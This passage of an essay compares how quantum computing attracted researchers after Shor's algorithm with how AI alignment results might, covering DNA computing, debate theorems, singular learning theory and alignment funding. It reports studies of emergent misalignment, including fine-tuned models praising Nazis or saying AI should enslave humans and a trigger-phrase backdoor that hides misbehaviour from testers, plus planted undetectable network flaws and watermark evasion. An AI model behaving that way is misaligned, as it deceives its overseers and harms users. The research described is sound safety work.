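Other countries built strong programmes without relying on the NSA. Scheidsteger and colleagues found that Austria's share of quantum technology papers from 2000 to 2018 was more than twice its share of all scientific papers, which they attribute to groups in Vienna and Innsbruck. Singapore's share was also unusually high, while the United States produced only about three quarters of the papers that its size in science would predict. But these figures begin in 2000, after the American agencies had shown that quantum computing was worth taking seriously. Ichikawa found that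 American papers on quantum computation up to 2003 had received more than five times as many citations as British papers, which ranked second. Without the agencies, the United States would probably have led by less, and hardware would have developed more slowly everywhere.

### DNA computing, the other surprise of 1994

In November 1994, the month Shor presented his paper at FOCS, Leonard Adleman published another surprising result about physics and computation. Adleman, one of the three inventors of RSA, had used DNA to solve a small puzzle, which was to find a route through seven points joined by 14 one-way links, from a given start to a given finish, that visited every point exactly once. Complexity theorists care about this problem because a fast method for large cases would also solve thousands of other hard problems quickly.

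Adleman gave each point its own sequence of 20 DNA letters. For each link, he made strands that combined the second half of one point's sequence with the first half of the next. He also added strands that stick to the sequence of a single point and so hold two links together end to end. When he mixed trillions of copies, they joined at random into strands representing possible routes. He then eliminated the wrong ones in stages:

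1. He copied only the strands that began and ended at the right points, until they greatly outnumbered the rest.
2. He sorted the strands by length and kept those with 140 letters, enough for seven points.
3. He used magnetic beads to pick out strands that contained the first of the five points in between, then from those the strands that contained the second, and so on for all five.

Any strand left at the end represented a correct route. The work took about a week, though a person could have solved the puzzle by hand in minutes. But the experiment had tested an enormous number of routes at once, and many computer scientists hoped to use larger test tubes to solve problems too hard for electronic computers.

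DNA computing drew a response as quickly as Shor's result did. Computer scientists, chemists and biologists met at Princeton in April 1995 for the first conference in a series that still continues, and DARPA and the NSF later funded the subject. It also had a use in code-breaking. In 1995 Dan Boneh, Christopher Dunworth and Richard Lipton described how DNA computing could find the key of DES, then the standard American cipher, in about four months of laboratory work.

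The difficulty was the amount of DNA required. Points in Adleman's puzzle had an average of two outgoing links, so each additional point roughly doubles the number of routes. The table assumes one strand for each of 2ⁿ routes through n points, with 20 DNA letters per point.

| Points | DNA needed |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.6 milligrams |
| 70 | 0.9 kilograms |
| 100 | 1.4 million tonnes |
| 150 | About 40% of the mass of the Earth |

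Juris Hartmanis, a founder of complexity theory, pointed out in 1995 that a puzzle with 200 points would need DNA weighing more than the Earth. The same problem made the threat to ciphers easy to avoid with longer keys. DES had a 56-bit key, and each additional bit doubles the DNA an attacker needs. Doubling the length of an RSA key, by contrast, makes an attack with Shor's algorithm take only about eight times as long.

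DNA computers also made errors, because strands sometimes stuck to the wrong partners or got lost during sorting. Researchers found ways to reduce these errors by repeating steps and using more copies. But nothing like the threshold theorem could have made the original plan practical, because it needed an impossible amount of DNA even with perfect chemistry. Better DNA algorithms could avoid making every candidate solution, but ordinary computers could use the same shortcuts. Shor's algorithm, by contrast, needed only a polynomial number of steps, and noise was the main obstacle to running them. Removing the noise with modest overhead therefore made the method practical, at least in principle.

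Complexity theorists could have predicted this, because a test tube of DNA is a very large number of slow, ordinary processors working in parallel and so does not challenge the extended Church–Turing thesis. In 2002 Adleman's group used DNA to find the one solution to a problem with about a million candidates. An electronic computer can check that many in well under a second. By then Adleman thought DNA computers were unlikely to compete with electronic ones.

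Many DNA computing researchers kept working with DNA but changed their aim. The chemist Ned Seeman had been building structures out of DNA since the 1980s, and Erik Winfree, a computer scientist, saw that small DNA tiles could carry out a computation as they assembled themselves. In 1998 they and their colleagues made flat crystals from such tiles. In 2006 Paul Rothemund, who had also come from DNA computing, folded long strands into shapes such as stars and smiling faces. Adleman's result brought computer scientists into a laboratory science, but they ended up designing molecules instead of solving hard search problems.

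### Which conditions look necessary

A result that outsiders can check for themselves looks close to necessary for a connected research community to form. Outsiders could check Shor's proof and Adleman's experiment, but other laboratories could not reliably reproduce cold fusion, and no connected community developed around it. Newcomers also needed work they could do with the skills they had. The circuit model provided such work in quantum computing, and chemists' existing methods for handling DNA provided it in DNA computing.

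Each field needed a way past its main obstacle to reach its original goal. DNA computing researchers didn't have one and gave up on outperforming electronic computers, but their mixed community survived because it found other work to do. If error correction had turned out to be impossible, quantum computing might have survived similarly, as a science of entanglement and precise measurement.

Money from security agencies, the collider's cancellation and the new institutes seem to have helped the merger without being necessary for it. Each made it easier for particular people to join or stay, but important researchers joined without it. It is harder to say whether the archive was necessary, but something like it would probably have developed soon anyway.

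These judgements rest on very few cases. Even six conditions that could each be present or absent would give 64 combinations, and quantum computing and DNA computing are only two of them. The two fields also differ in several ways at once. Shor's algorithm overturned a central belief in computer science and Adleman's experiment did not, so the lack of a practical speed-up may not be the only reason DNA computing attracted fewer theorists. Historians also remember both fields because something came of them. A fair test would include striking results that seemed to connect two disciplines but attracted almost nobody, and those are much harder to find.

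## Whether a result in AI alignment could do what Shor's did

The history of quantum computing suggests that five properties helped Shor's factoring algorithm attract people from other fields. None of them is specific to physics, so one can look for them in AI alignment results.

- Outsiders could check it quickly. Lagarias and Vazirani needed no equipment and very little time.
- It was in a language they knew. Mathematicians recognised the number theory, and physicists recognised the interference once Ekert had explained it.
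- It contradicted something they believed, the extended Church–Turing thesis.
- It mattered to someone with money, because intelligence agencies depend on ciphers and break other people's.
- It left clear next problems, starting with how to build a gate and what to do about noise.

Shor's result also threatened anyone who relied on RSA, and the agencies paid for research partly to find out how much danger they were in. A proof that a common way of training AI is dangerous might therefore recruit as many people as a method for making AI safe. But the proof would have to be as hard to dismiss as Shor's, and most warnings about AI have been forecasts or arguments.

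### Two AI systems and a weak judge

The alignment result most like Shor's in form is a theorem in complexity theory from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). The paper proposes a way to train AI systems on tasks too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, until a human judge picks a winner. Training rewards each system for winning. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which may be true of only some subjects.

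One of their examples, counting primes, shows how a weak judge can check a strong debater. There are 168 primes below 1,000. Suppose one system, Alice, says there are 170, with 97 below 500 and 73 above. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half in two, and after about ten rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests to see if it is prime. For the primes below a billion, 30 rounds would be enough. The judge never has to count the primes, but Bob has to know the right totals.

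According to the theorem, debate with optimal play before a polynomial-time judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks a single system's answers can settle problems in NP, which most complexity theorists believe is a much smaller class.

The proof takes two sentences and cites a textbook, so complexity theorists could check it in minutes, but it can't have surprised them. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer had studied essentially the same contest under another name in 1981. Irving and his colleagues called their complexity arguments "analogies only", because the theorem gives both debaters unlimited computing power.

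They also ran a small experiment with handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. With random pixels, it identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate, two players each revealed three pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong digit that it had to name in advance. The judge sided with the honest player 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%. But unlike debaters in an ordinary argument, who can lie about nearly anything, the players could not lie about the colour of a pixel.

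### Who took up the debate theorem

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, removed the honest debater's need for unlimited computing power. In their version, it needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with no limits. The judge consults a human a fixed number of times, however long the task. They also wrote a machine-checked proof of one of the main theorems. The drawback is that the debater must be able to write out its whole argument in steps that people could judge.

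Debaters can avoid writing everything out by breaking a claim into parts and arguing about only one, as Alice and Bob did with the primes. A dishonest debater can exploit this. Suppose Alice claims a certain large number is prime, when it is the product of two secret primes. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. A fast test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, so Bob knows one of her ten claims is false, but he would have to factor the number to say which. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it also came up in earlier experiments on debate.

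In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) changed Bob's task to giving a probability for each of Alice's claims. She picks one, says whether his probability is too high or too low, and earns a reward proportional to his error. If one claim in ten is false and neither of them can tell which, Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, and his estimate for it is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw in the same way again, he is off by about one point, so hiding it earns her very little.

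An honest Alice can win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts can't overturn the conclusion. If two thirds of many studies find that a drug works, a few bad studies won't change the conclusion. A long mathematical proof fails if one step is wrong, so this method would reject many correct proofs.

The main theorem in the first version of that paper had an error in its definition of stability. Three theorists from Berkeley and the University of Texas at Austin found it, fixed it and became co-authors of the July 2026 revision. This is good evidence that outsiders could check the result and cared enough to do so. But this took about a year, whereas Lagarias found the small error in Shor's discrete logarithm algorithm almost at once.

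Other theorists found debate relevant to their own subject. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose an ordinary circuit with s gates can compute the answer. Alice writes down the value of every gate, Bob names one that she got wrong, and the judge checks only that gate. The judge reads log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a circuit of a million gates.

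The same formula works in reverse. Proving that a problem in NP with n input bits needs at least log₂ n + 6 bits of judging would show that it needs a circuit of at least 8n gates. The best bound proved for an explicit problem is about 5n, and complexity theorists have tried for decades to improve it. They could therefore have a reason to study debate even if they don't care about AI. Two of the co-authors, Ilan Newman of Haifa and Mario Szegedy of Rutgers, are university complexity theorists.

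A third group, at MIT, wants to do without the second debater. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, point out that debate needs two equally capable systems, one of which is truthful. A famous theorem from around 1990, IP = PSPACE, shows that a weak checker can question a single all-powerful but untrustworthy machine and still learn the answer to any problem in PSPACE. But the theorem fails if the computation includes a black box, such as a person's judgement. Chen and her colleagues got round this for tasks whose result would stay the same even if a small share of the human judgements were wrong.

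Suppose that checking a contract takes 10,000 judgements, and that the conclusion still holds if up to 1% of them are wrong. The AI commits to a full list of answers, using a cryptographic code that stops it from changing any of them later, and proves that its conclusion follows from the list. The checker then picks 200 answers at random and asks a person to judge each one. If more than 1% of the list is wrong, all 200 pass only about 13% of the time, and three rounds of checks reduce this to about one in 400. A contract ten times as long would still need only 200 human judgements per round.

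Eight university theorists worked on these three papers, a small but real sign of recruitment, but the papers came seven or eight years after the original theorem. According to the 2025 paper, earlier theory on the design of debates consisted mainly of two papers, whereas quantum error correction went from nothing to the threshold theorem in about two and a half years. The MIT group and one Austin theorist also acknowledge grants for alignment research, so money may have brought them in as much as the theorem did.

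### Models that learned more than insecure code

Betley and colleagues (2025) reported a different kind of result in *Emergent Misalignment*. They further trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with insecure code and doesn't tell the user about the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of eight questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some praised Nazis, recommended dangerous acts or said that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to these questions.

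As a control, the team trained another copy on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a computer security class. That copy did not become broadly misaligned, so the code alone can't explain the change. The apparent intention behind the code seems to matter. Another version of the model wrote insecure code only when the request contained a certain phrase, and its other bad behaviour also depended on that phrase. Someone who tested this model without knowing the phrase would have found almost nothing wrong.

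Outsiders could repeat the experiment, because OpenAI sold this kind of extra training as a service and the team also tested models that anyone could download. Before publishing, the team showed a list of possible outcomes to other researchers, who rated the real ones as very surprising. *Nature* published a version in January 2026, so the result reached scientists far outside AI.

It also raised the obvious question of why it happened. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect in a model with half a billion parameters, small enough for a student to study on one graphics card. The main downloadable model in the original work had 32 billion. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found patterns of activity inside a model that corresponded to a "toxic" character and helped to produce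 the behaviour. It also found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour.

That remedy may be one reason the result has not had more effect on other disciplines. RSA's users could not protect themselves from Shor's algorithm by choosing longer keys, but an AI company can easily supply a few hundred examples. The best-known follow-ups came from people who already worked on language models, and no group from another discipline has reorganised its work around the finding in the way that Wineland's group did after hearing about Shor's factoring algorithm. The result also gave mathematicians less to work on, because it is a set of percentages that vary with the model, the questions and the training data.

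### A theorem that attracted a geometer

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained network. One piece of mathematics used there, singular learning theory, did persuade an established mathematician to change fields. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe began developing it in the late 1990s for reasons unrelated to alignment.

Statisticians often choose between models by adding a penalty for complexity to a measure of how badly each model fits the data. With n data points and d parameters, a standard penalty is (d/2) × log n. Watanabe proved that for models such as neural networks, d/2 should be replaced by a smaller number, λ, which depends on the shape of the set of best parameters. For example, suppose a model predicts y as a × b × x, when y is actually noise around 0. Every pair with a = 0 or b = 0 fits equally well, so the best parameters form two crossing lines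 instead of a single point. Here λ is 1/2, so the two-parameter model gets roughly the standard penalty for one parameter.

Algebraic geometers routinely study points where lines or surfaces cross, and computing λ uses a deep theorem from their field. Daniel Murfet, an algebraic geometer in Melbourne, gave up a tenured post to apply the theory to alignment at Timaeus. He and his colleagues estimated λ repeatedly while small language models trained, and found that changes in λ marked distinct stages of learning. He has now founded Resolution, a theory-focused organisation, with Geoffrey Irving and others.

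Murfet's move resembles Kitaev's and Freedman's because he too found a use for mathematics he already knew. But it is one case, and the theorem is only distantly connected to alignment. Watanabe proved it for an idealised kind of learning that differs from how companies train their models. Even a perfect estimate of λ would show only how complicated a network's solution is, and a harmful solution can be as simple as a harmless one.

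| | Factoring (1994) | Debate (2018) | Emergent misalignment (2025) | Singular learning theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders could check it | Within days | Within minutes | By repeating a cheap experiment | With training in geometry |
| Whose language | Mathematicians, then physicists | Complexity theorists | Machine learning researchers | Algebraic geometers |
| Belief it contradicted | Ordinary computers can efficiently simulate any other | None | Narrow training has narrow effects | Complexity depends on the number of parameters |
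| Who had a reason to pay | Intelligence agencies | AI companies, later governments | AI companies | Funders of alignment research |
| Next problem | Build a gate, control noise | Limit the debaters' computing power | Explain the effect | Connect λ to behaviour |
| Known newcomers | Atomic physicists within months | Eight theorists on the 2026 papers | No clear group from another discipline | Murfet |

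The main gap is in the third row. Debate is the result most likely to interest theorists, but it did not contradict anything they believed. Emergent misalignment mostly surprised people who were already in AI.

### What would the theorem say?

Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist who has also worked on alignment since 2022, has a more basic objection. OpenAI's alignment team recruited him partly in the hope that theorems like IP = PSPACE would help people control powerful AI. But those theorems apply only to precise mathematical statements. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, he asks how anyone would write "this AI will be nice and will do what I want" as such a statement, and suggests that doing so may be most of the problem.

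Aaronson explained the difficulty more fully to Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research. The proof of IP = PSPACE takes the logic gates that compute an answer and rewrites them as polynomials, whose properties can expose a machine's false claims. This works for the claim that White can force a win at chess, because a circuit can follow the rules that define a win. It doesn't work for the claim that an AI loves humanity, because there is no circuit for that. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, asked Aaronson every week for a definition of goodness in terms of complexity theory, and Aaronson never had much progress to report.

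Aaronson thinks that a science needs either a clear mathematical theory or data, because researchers need something outside themselves to show them when they are wrong. Quantum computing had almost no relevant data for decades but an excellent theory. Deep learning has plenty of data but no comparable theory. In his view, alignment had neither until language models became good enough to experiment on. If he is right, alignment research should now produce experimental surprises like emergent misalignment more easily than theorems like Shor's.

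One reply is that quantum computing also lacked something essential in 1994, an agreed way to deal with noise. Its history does show that a field can grow while its main obstacle remains, but quantum computing had a defined goal from the start. Nobody disputed what a factor was, because anyone could check an answer by multiplying the two numbers. Physicists also agreed on what a remedy for noise had to achieve. They already had equations for noise, and Unruh used them within a year to calculate how fast a quantum memory would decay.

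Aaronson draws a better historical parallel, with the definition of proof. A mathematician of the 1700s would probably have thought it hopeless to define what a proof is. Logicians had done it by the early twentieth century, and their definition led to Gödel's theorems about what mathematicians can't prove. Aaronson hopes that explanation and causation can be defined in the same way, and that this would help people understand why an AI gave a certain answer. The precedent gives some reason to think this is possible, but also that it could take a long time, since logicians needed more than a century.

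Debate uses human judgement instead of a definition of a good answer. The 2023 theorem treats that judgement as a black box and guarantees only that the AI's answer will match what people would conclude after checking every step, so the AI will be wrong whenever they would be.

### Smaller problems with exact statements

Theorists have also found parts of alignment that they can state exactly. Christiano, who worked on quantum computing before he turned to AI, asked when a network's good behaviour has an explanation. For example, a random network might read 20 bits and give ten numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative. The chance that all ten are negative for any one input is one in 1,024. There are about a million inputs, so roughly 1,000 of them should give ten negatives, and it would be an enormous coincidence if none did. Christiano conjectures that whenever a network never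 gives ten negatives, there is some short evidence, which a computer can check quickly, that the network isn't just random.

If the ten negatives stand for a catastrophe, the conjecture implies that a network that never causes one has a structure that someone could in principle identify. Aaronson doubts this and suspects that such networks would usually avoid the catastrophe for no reason anyone could find. He and an undergraduate, John Dunbar, have worked out which random networks the question makes sense for. With some common designs, a random network gives almost the same output for every input, so there is nothing to explain.

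Another problem, from Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center, is whether a short summary of a model's training could help people understand the model as much as the full record would. Aaronson's possible counterexample comes from the mathematics of RSA. Suppose the full record is the exponent 1,000, and people want to raise various numbers to that power and find the remainders after dividing by 21. For any number that shares no factor with 21, exponents that differ by a multiple of 12 give the same remainder, so 4 is a perfect summary of 1,000. But the 12 comes from the factors of 21, as (3 − 1) × (7 − 1), and when 21 is replaced by a number with hundreds of digits, nobody knows how to find the equivalent of 12 without factoring. A good summary can therefore exist even when people without a quantum computer have no practical way to find it.

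Exact problems seem to attract theorists, even when they are far from the centre of alignment. Aaronson's best-known work at OpenAI was a way to mark text as written by a language model. At each step, the model assigns a probability p to each possible next word. The scheme uses a secret key to give each word a random-looking number r between 0 and 1, then picks the word with the largest r^(1/p). Without the key, the choices are indistinguishable from the model's usual ones. Someone with the key can detect the mark because the chosen words have suspiciously high r. Several cryptographers and theorists, including Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir, have since gone well beyond his scheme. OpenAI never used Aaronson's scheme, and a student can defeat it by having the model write an essay in French and then translating it.

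Proof may also matter more for safety than for other uses of AI. In a comment under *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, Aaronson recalls that Sutskever and others gave him this argument when he joined OpenAI. A company can sell a product because it worked in every test, but a test on today's models may reveal little about a much more capable one.

### Three results that might be enough

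Nobody has yet found a result with all five properties, but existing work suggests what one might look like.

A threshold theorem for human oversight would show that if people make mistakes on less than a certain share of small questions, they can check AI work of any length as reliably as they like, with modest extra work. Chen and colleagues have part of this, for tasks that can already tolerate some wrong answers. They suggest that asking several people the same question could make many other tasks robust enough too, but nobody has proved a general theorem. Complexity and coding theorists would know the tools and could check such a proof. The theorem would contradict the common belief that people can't supervise something much more capable than themselves, and AI companies would want to use it. Researchers would then need to measure how often people actually make mistakes.

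A majority vote among human judges helps only if they tend to make different mistakes. If they all share the same misconception, the vote is wrong as often as a single judge, so a result that relied on voting would leave shared mistakes uncorrected. Quantum error correction has the same weakness, but engineers could find the cause of a burst of errors on a chip and remove it, while nobody can redesign human judges in that way.

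The bad-news version would be a proof that ordinary training can produce a model that passes every feasible test but still misbehaves on a particular input. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and three other cryptographers argued that a saboteur could plant such a flaw in certain simple networks, and that finding it would be as hard as a well-known problem about random networks of points. Others have since pointed out technical difficulties with their argument. The new result would have to show that the flaw can arise without a saboteur, and in the large models that companies sell. Cryptographers could check the proof, and it would contradict the belief that enough testing makes a model safe. Armed forces and intelligence agencies that use AI would have an obvious reason to fund the search for training methods that avoid the flaw.

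Such a proof might apply only to contrived models, as the first quantum speed-ups applied only to contrived problems, and people could then ignore it. Even a convincing proof would not show how often the danger occurs in practice, and it would not provide a remedy, just as Shor's algorithm did not provide a new cipher.

The third possibility is a practical method for proving that a given network never produces a certain output. It would go much further than Christiano's conjecture, which is only about whether evidence exists for random networks. Anyone could check the method by running it on a model they knew well. It would contradict the view that large networks are too complicated to understand, and the makers of medical devices or aircraft might pay for it as readily as AI companies. Mathematicians and physicists would have plenty of work extending it to larger models. But AI systems might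 do much of that work before these researchers arrived, since Resolution is already investing heavily in automated research and expects theory to make automation easier.

Someone would still have to specify the forbidden output. That is easy if the output is ten negative numbers, and probably manageable if it is a command that deletes a company's files, but nobody knows how to specify advice that slowly makes a person worse off.

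## Whether alignment could absorb an influx

A result that attracted hundreds of people to AI alignment would do little good if they couldn't find a paid position, a supervisor or a problem they could make progress on. Paid positions in quantum computing were slow to appear, and some early graduates had to look abroad for faculty jobs. Alignment has more money and more organisations than quantum computing had in 1994, and a few people have already moved to it from quantum computing.

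### Three researchers from quantum computing

Scott Aaronson had studied the powers and limits of quantum computers for about twenty years when OpenAI recruited him in 2022, and he took two years' leave from the University of Texas at Austin. Since 2025, a three-year grant from Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has paid for a group in Austin that applies theoretical computer science to alignment. When Aaronson announced the grant, he already had two doctoral students and several undergraduates working on alignment. He also offered the group as a "consulting shop" for anyone in the field with a theoretical problem.

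Aaronson still works on quantum computing, and students can apply to work with him on either that or alignment. But he wrote in 2025 that his chances of new quantum grants depended partly on whether the National Science Foundation survived as "more than a shadow of what it was". In the 1990s, a steady grant for particle physics gave Preskill time to explore quantum computing. Aaronson was in nearly the opposite position, because funding for alignment looked safer than funding for quantum computing.

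Paul Christiano, a former student of Aaronson's, worked with him on a new version of Wiesner's unforgeable banknotes, published in 2012. Only the bank could check Wiesner's notes, because checking one required knowing its secret states. Aaronson and Christiano's design lets anyone check a note, but only the bank can make one. Christiano later led OpenAI's alignment team and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in Berkeley, which tries to explain mathematically what neural networks do.

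Some people in AI safety doubt that this is a good use of Aaronson's talent. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments and crude tricks, and that progress in alignment probably will too. Aaronson agrees that recent progress has been almost entirely empirical but still thinks proofs matter for safety.

Michael Nielsen, who co-wrote the standard quantum computing textbook, worked on the subject at Los Alamos in 1997 and 1998. He later wrote a book about neural networks and attended OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015, but declined further involvement. In *Which Future?* (2026), he explains that he couldn't work well on something whose long-run effects might be terrible. He now writes about the risks of AI at the Astera Institute and criticizes technical alignment research.

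None of these researchers changed direction the way Wineland's group did, within months of hearing about one algorithm. OpenAI approached Aaronson, and Nielsen had written his first neural network as a teenager. Aaronson says that after a few years in alignment he has a collection of separate problems but no systematic answer to what a theorist should do.

### Jobs and supervisors

By September 2025 about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, in about 70 organisations, up from about 300 in 2022. These rough estimates include people working on interpretability and model testing as well as alignment in the narrow sense, but miss many academics whose groups don't use the word "safety". ARC, one of the few places devoted to theory, had about four researchers.

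In late 2025, hiring managers across AI alignment said they had plenty of talented junior applicants but too few senior people to supervise them. Their organisations could not train many newcomers, so they mostly hired people who needed little supervision. Most of the founders of quantum computing, by contrast, were already professors when they entered the field, so they had salaries and could take on students at once. Alignment might therefore absorb fifty tenured mathematicians more easily than fifty new graduates, and the mathematicians could supervise some of the graduates.

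Most existing routes into the field are short programmes for people early in their careers. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists many that pay a stipend and require no PhD, but warns that application periods are short and that many of those for the coming winter had closed by October. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg surveyed the projects offered by four of these programmes while applying for AI safety research jobs, "mostly unsuccessfully, so far". One applicant's experience is weak evidence, but it fits what the managers described.

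Theorists have fewer choices. ARC takes graduate students and postdocs from mathematics, theoretical computer science and theoretical physics for ten weeks, and hopes to offer some of them permanent jobs. Aaronson's group advertised two-year postdoctoral fellowships starting in autumn 2026. Anthropic has a paid residency of six weeks to six months for established researchers.

### The Alignment Project

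The largest recent test of academic interest was the Alignment Project, a fund open to researchers from any discipline and country. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched it in July 2025. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, fewer than one in 13 applications.

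The applications outnumbered the people in the 2025 estimate of the whole technical field. Some must have come from people already in the field, and the institute doesn't report how many came from newcomers. But the applications came from 466 institutions, far more than the 70 organisations in that estimate, so most of the institutions weren't included in it. Many academics were evidently willing to work on alignment, or at least to describe their work that way for a grant, without any result like Shor's to attract them.

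Two of the grants show what outsiders might bring. Eva Silverstein, a theoretical physicist at Stanford, and her colleague Surya Ganguli are studying the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training. Standard procedures work well, but nobody can predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Silverstein helped develop an alternative that treats the network like a particle moving over a landscape without losing energy. Physicists can calculate how much time such a particle spends in each region, so the outcome of training follows a known probability distribution. The project will test whether this works at a useful scale and whether it lets people steer training towards better-behaved solutions. In the other project, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives to AI. They are asking, among other things, what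 an AI system should remember or deliberately forget, which nobody can choose for a human employee.

Theorists also helped guide the fund. The AI Security Institute's list of advisers includes Shafi Goldwasser, whose work on hidden flaws in networks might lead to a bad-news theorem, and Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University. Both argue for methods with provable guarantees.

Governments, charities and AI companies provided the money. The total grew from £15 million to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, by the time the institute announced the awards on 20 February 2026. Funding averaged about £450,000 per project, but the total is less than half the $100 million that DARPA's QuIST programme cost two decades earlier.

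The UK government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, promised a second round of grants, which the AI Security Institute expected to open that summer. The institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Its *Grants* describes an earlier Challenge Fund, which offered up to £200,000 per project, but mainly for work on security and misuse. The change matters a good deal to the more than 700 unsuccessful applicants. A professor who plans to move a group into a new subject needs to know that there will be money in three years, as Preskill learned when DARPA cut his award.

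### Mathematicians with a reason to leave

Preskill was ready to think about other things in 1994 partly because Congress had cancelled the collider. Many young mathematicians had a comparable shock in 2026. In May, a language model disproved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, and in September, AI generated a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future* that AI can now produce a decent result within an hour with little or no human help.

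That autumn, *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. 69.9% said their chances of staying in academic mathematics had gone down over the previous couple of months. Nearly all the answers arrived before 6 October, when OpenAI released solutions to more than 700 other open problems.

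The survey counts a fall from 90% to 85% the same as a fall from 90% to 10%, so it doesn't show that 70% will leave. It spread through colleagues, mailing lists and group chats, so people with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer. Its organisers warn against treating it as rigorous science. But Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on conversations with more than 20 mathematicians, many of whom were optimistic about their own work in the near future. *Math after AI (2026)* argues that society will still need mathematicians to teach and to keep new knowledge intelligible.

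But the mood among mathematicians had changed. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration whose first 25 signatories had all won the Fields Medal. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes grief and anger, and quotes a warning that without adaptation "there's just no more math in 50 years".

Few of the published answers mention moving into alignment. One respondent was considering a move into AI safety if they became worried enough about the risk to humanity and believed the move would make a difference. A proof that ordinary training is dangerous might meet the first condition, and a method that worked might meet the second. Several others thought the danger from AI was far more important than the future of mathematics, and one compared worrying about mathematics to a dinosaur fretting that the meteor's shadow will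 spoil a day at the beach. None of their published comments mentions a plan to work on the danger, which suggests that people can believe in it without seeing anything useful they could do about it.

The comparison with the collider also has a serious flaw. The cancellation took away the data particle physicists had hoped for but left their skills as valuable as before, whereas AI threatens the value of mathematicians' skills. If mathematicians leave their field because machines prove theorems faster than they can, they will face the same competition when they try to prove theorems about alignment.

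### Wentworth's case for physicists

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the field has grown by recruiting the wrong people. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he compares most of its work to a drunk searching for his lost keys under a streetlight, where it is easy to look, instead of in the park where he dropped them. In his account, one newcomer spends a few months on a central problem, correctly sees that it is too hard and gives up, while another picks an easier problem, gets presentable results and wins more funding. After several years, the field consists mostly of people who chose easier problems, whether or not those problems matter.

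Wentworth also thinks newcomers flinch from hard problems because they can't see a way to begin. He has met physicists who can, and he thinks the work takes about the skill of a physics postdoc, though he has only an undergraduate degree himself. He blames university effective altruism clubs for sending the field students with ordinary technical degrees. If physicists did come, he would like them to form a mostly separate community so they wouldn't pick up the field's habits.

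One later reviewer of Wentworth's essay said it was wrong about the technical backgrounds of people in a leading training programme, and that much of what Wentworth calls searching under the streetlight is a sensible preference for problems people can solve. Another found the essay's description of the field insightful but thought good researchers could also make progress by following their curiosity.

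Quantum computing's history supports Wentworth on training, since nearly all its founders had years of it. It gives less support to his contempt for easy problems. Simon's impractical problem led to the factoring algorithm, and Peres's code for ordinary computing became part of Shor's nine-qubit code. Haroche and Raimond, who were as well trained as anyone, considered the hard problem directly and concluded that it was hopeless. The shared offices at Caltech also weaken the case for a separate community.

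Wentworth's worry about dilution is more serious for alignment than it was for quantum computing. Newcomers to quantum computing soon far outnumbered the small circle of 1993, but a weak paper on factoring could not pass for a strong one for long, because anyone competent could check the algorithm. Alignment researchers often disagree about whether a result is progress. A thousand newcomers would outnumber the people counted in the 2025 estimate, and whatever they found easiest to publish could come to define the field.

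### Nielsen's objection

Nielsen doubts that training more alignment researchers would make the world safer. Companies need their products to do what customers want, and he thinks nearly all technical alignment work helps with that. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. The technique made chatbots more useful and less likely to embarrass the companies selling them. Better products bring faster adoption, which creates demand for more alignment researchers, and the cycle repeats. Christiano, one of the technique's inventors, discussed its overall effect in a 2023 essay that Nielsen calls thoughtful but unconvincing.

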